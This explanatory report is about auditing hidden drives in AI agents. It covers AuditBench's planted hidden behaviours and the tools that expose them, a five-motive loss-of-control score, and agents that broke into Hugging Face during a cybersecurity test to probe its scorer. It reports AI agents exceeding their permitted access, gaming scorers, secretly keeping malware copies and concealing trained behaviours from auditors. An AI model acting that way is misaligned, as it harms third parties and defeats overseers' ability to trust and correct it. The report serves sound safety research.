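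A learned reward function may have no separate terms to log, but the auditor can probe it with test situations or compare it with a second reward function, such as one written by hand. Adding up the differences over a round trip is more useful than comparing the raw numbers, which can be misleading because two reward functions can differ almost everywhere and still have the same optimal policies. Suppose the learned function gives 3 more than the handwritten one for entering a storeroom and 3 less for leaving it. Without discounting, the differences cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. If the learned function gives only 1 less for leaving, the agent earns an extra 2 on each round trip and may prefer the storeroom to its task. However, this check covers only the trips the auditor thinks of trying.

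An auditor can infer a learned drive only from the model's behaviour or its network's internal activity, and ordinary behaviour may not reveal it. The agents that collected useless keys, for example, had looked sensible while keys were scarce.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditor can find a behaviour that a model hides. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having secret geopolitical loyalties.

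Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. Half of each group received a stronger version of this training, which also penalised confessions.

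The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each tool:

| What the auditor had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
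| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many prompts | 58.0% |

The idea of having the model write the user's message comes from Marks and colleagues (2025). A model that has learned not to reveal its objective when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as someone else. But the three techniques at the bottom of the table helped only when another language model generated many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

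The two groups of models behind the 58.0% figure also had very different results. Continuing plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% for those trained on demonstrations. This is probably because a model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues a text. A drive left over from a curiosity bonus would come from rewards for exploring, and there might be no documents describing it. It would therefore probably be harder to expose, like the behaviours trained through demonstrations, although the team didn't use reinforcement learning to plant any of the behaviours.

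Tools that work on the network's internal activity helped less than the best prompts. Some describe the activity in words, some split it into features that people can interpret, and others push it in a chosen direction. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the auditor sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess.

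The auditor's findings also depended on the situations it tried. With chat alone, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage. A model that explores only when it has nothing else to do might not do so in either kind of test.

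Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor was also told that there was a behaviour to find, and it could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would need to work out which guess to believe.

### A curiosity score for 13 models

Another approach is to test for particular motives. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for five motives that could lead a model away from what people intend. The five are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety. The paper defines curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and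 measures it with two tasks:

- The model receives 200 ambiguous queries, and its score is the share to which it responds with a clarifying question.
- The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which it can explore something unknown at a cost to safety, and its score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

The curiosity score is the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models generally scored lower for curiosity than for the other motives. Many scored around 0.5 or higher for bias in favour of AI and for sycophancy. Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking were in between and varied a lot from model to model. Qwen3.5-27B, the model the team later retrained, scored no more than 0.3 for curiosity.

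The clarifying questions don't fit the paper's definition of curiosity, because a model that asks what the user meant is checking its instructions rather than going beyond them. Suppose one model asks for clarification on 160 of the 200 queries and never chooses the dangerous exploration. Its curiosity score is (0.80 + 0)/2 = 0.40. A second model never asks and chooses the dangerous option half the time, so its score is (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25. The safer model gets the higher score. When Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B, they targeted the motives where it had scored above 0.3. By that rule, a developer would train the safer model to be less curious and leave the other unchanged.

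The multiple-choice questions are closer to the definition, but choosing to explore doesn't show that a model has a drive. It might explore because the question makes the information seem useful, or because a bold choice suits the character it has been asked to play. Researchers could check by changing one detail of each question at a time. If a model explores 40% of the time when the information would help with its task and 2% of the time when it would not, it is treating information as a means. If it explores about 40% of the time in both cases, and that share falls only slowly as exploring becomes less safe, a drive is more plausible. The model would also have to behave this way when it was using real tools and nobody had listed exploring as an option.

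Huang and colleagues ran simulated tool-use tasks and labelled five of their 20 scenarios as involving curiosity. In one, an agent has to analyse malware and then destroy it. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B secretly kept a copy, which the scenario description attributes to "intense curiosity". But the agent's instructions were to put a copy in a hidden folder before deleting the original, so the result is at least as good evidence of obedience as of curiosity.

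The paper reports a correlation of 0.84 between a model's overall risk score and how often it failed in these scenarios. This is impressive for the framework as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the curiosity tasks measure curiosity. The overall score multiplies the average score for the five motives by two other factors, one of which is the model's ability to cause harm, so the correlation could be just as high if the curiosity tasks measured nothing.

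Retraining Qwen3.5-27B against its three highest-scoring motives reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Retraining it against all five had the same effect, so adding curiosity and power-seeking brought no visible benefit. However, the total amount of training was similar, so the model trained against all five had less practice on each motive.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts of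 the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents left for one another on a message board. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept working together after finding the answers and turned their attention to the scoring system. They had a practical reason for this, although it sounds like curiosity. Each agent had to obtain a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, which is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags instead. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any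 flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour for joining. Each agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
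| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. The 97 agents are also not independent evidence, because they read the same message board and could pick up reasons from one another. Most of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

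### Means, drive or imitation

The simplest explanation is that the agents wanted information to help them get a passing score. One agent set up an experiment to learn more about the scorer, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because it decided that the existing evidence was strong enough and that the experiment might ruin its own result. An agent that valued the information for its own sake would have had less reason to stop. Another agent, which coordinated much of the work, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others found no connection to the programs in the test, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

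Some of what Wijk and colleagues found doesn't fit this explanation. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results only others would see. One agent mentioned both the intellectual value of a piece of work and its possible use to a peer.

Training may therefore have given these agents a drive, but not necessarily curiosity. An agent that sacrifices its own score for the group behaves more as if it had learned to cooperate than as if it were curious, and one researcher told the investigators that training had included some collaboration between agents. Agents might also have learned to investigate scorers in particular, if that often raised their reward in training. The investigation does not show that OpenAI trained either model with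 a curiosity bonus, but outsiders can't rule it out unless OpenAI discloses the rewards it used. OpenAI had some details of the main model's training removed from the investigators' report.

A third possibility is that the agents were imitating the human writing that language models first learn from. Fiction is full of excited discoveries, conspiracies and noble sacrifices, and one agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noticed parallels with "The Terrarium", a story on the same forum. In both, agents use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves, especially those running out of time for their task. This doesn't show that the models had read the story. The investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had tended to look at moments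 when agents made large advances. A model could also take its tone from fiction while choosing its actions to get a better score.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Transcripts alone can't settle the matter, because an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. Researchers would have to run the agents again with one thing changed. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts:

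| Change | Information as a means | Drive to explore | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the agents that they know exactly how the scorer works | They stop investigating it | They find something else to explore | They stop only if the situation no longer resembles a familiar story |
| Leave files nearby that the agents know cannot affect any agent's score | They ignore the files | They open them | They open them if a typical character would |
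| Retrain the model without tasks in which exploring raised its reward | Little change, if it can still plan | Less exploration | Little change |
| Retrain the model without stories about AI agents | Little change | Little change | Less of the behaviour |

The test with the files is the most direct check for curiosity, and it needs no retraining. The hard part is making it clear to the agents that the files won't raise their score. Otherwise, an agent trying only to maximize its score might open them in case they help, as these agents did when they searched Hugging Face. Researchers could also deduct a little of the agents' remaining time for each file opened, and measure how much time they give up.

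METR has called for investigations that could answer such questions. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate which motives drove the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The July investigation could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also could not run new tests on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either.

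GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, so other researchers could use it to try the tests that need no retraining. The results would be only indirect evidence about the main model, which OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". A persistent model will search in more places than one that stops early, even if a high score is the only objective of both, and this can easily look like curiosity in a transcript.
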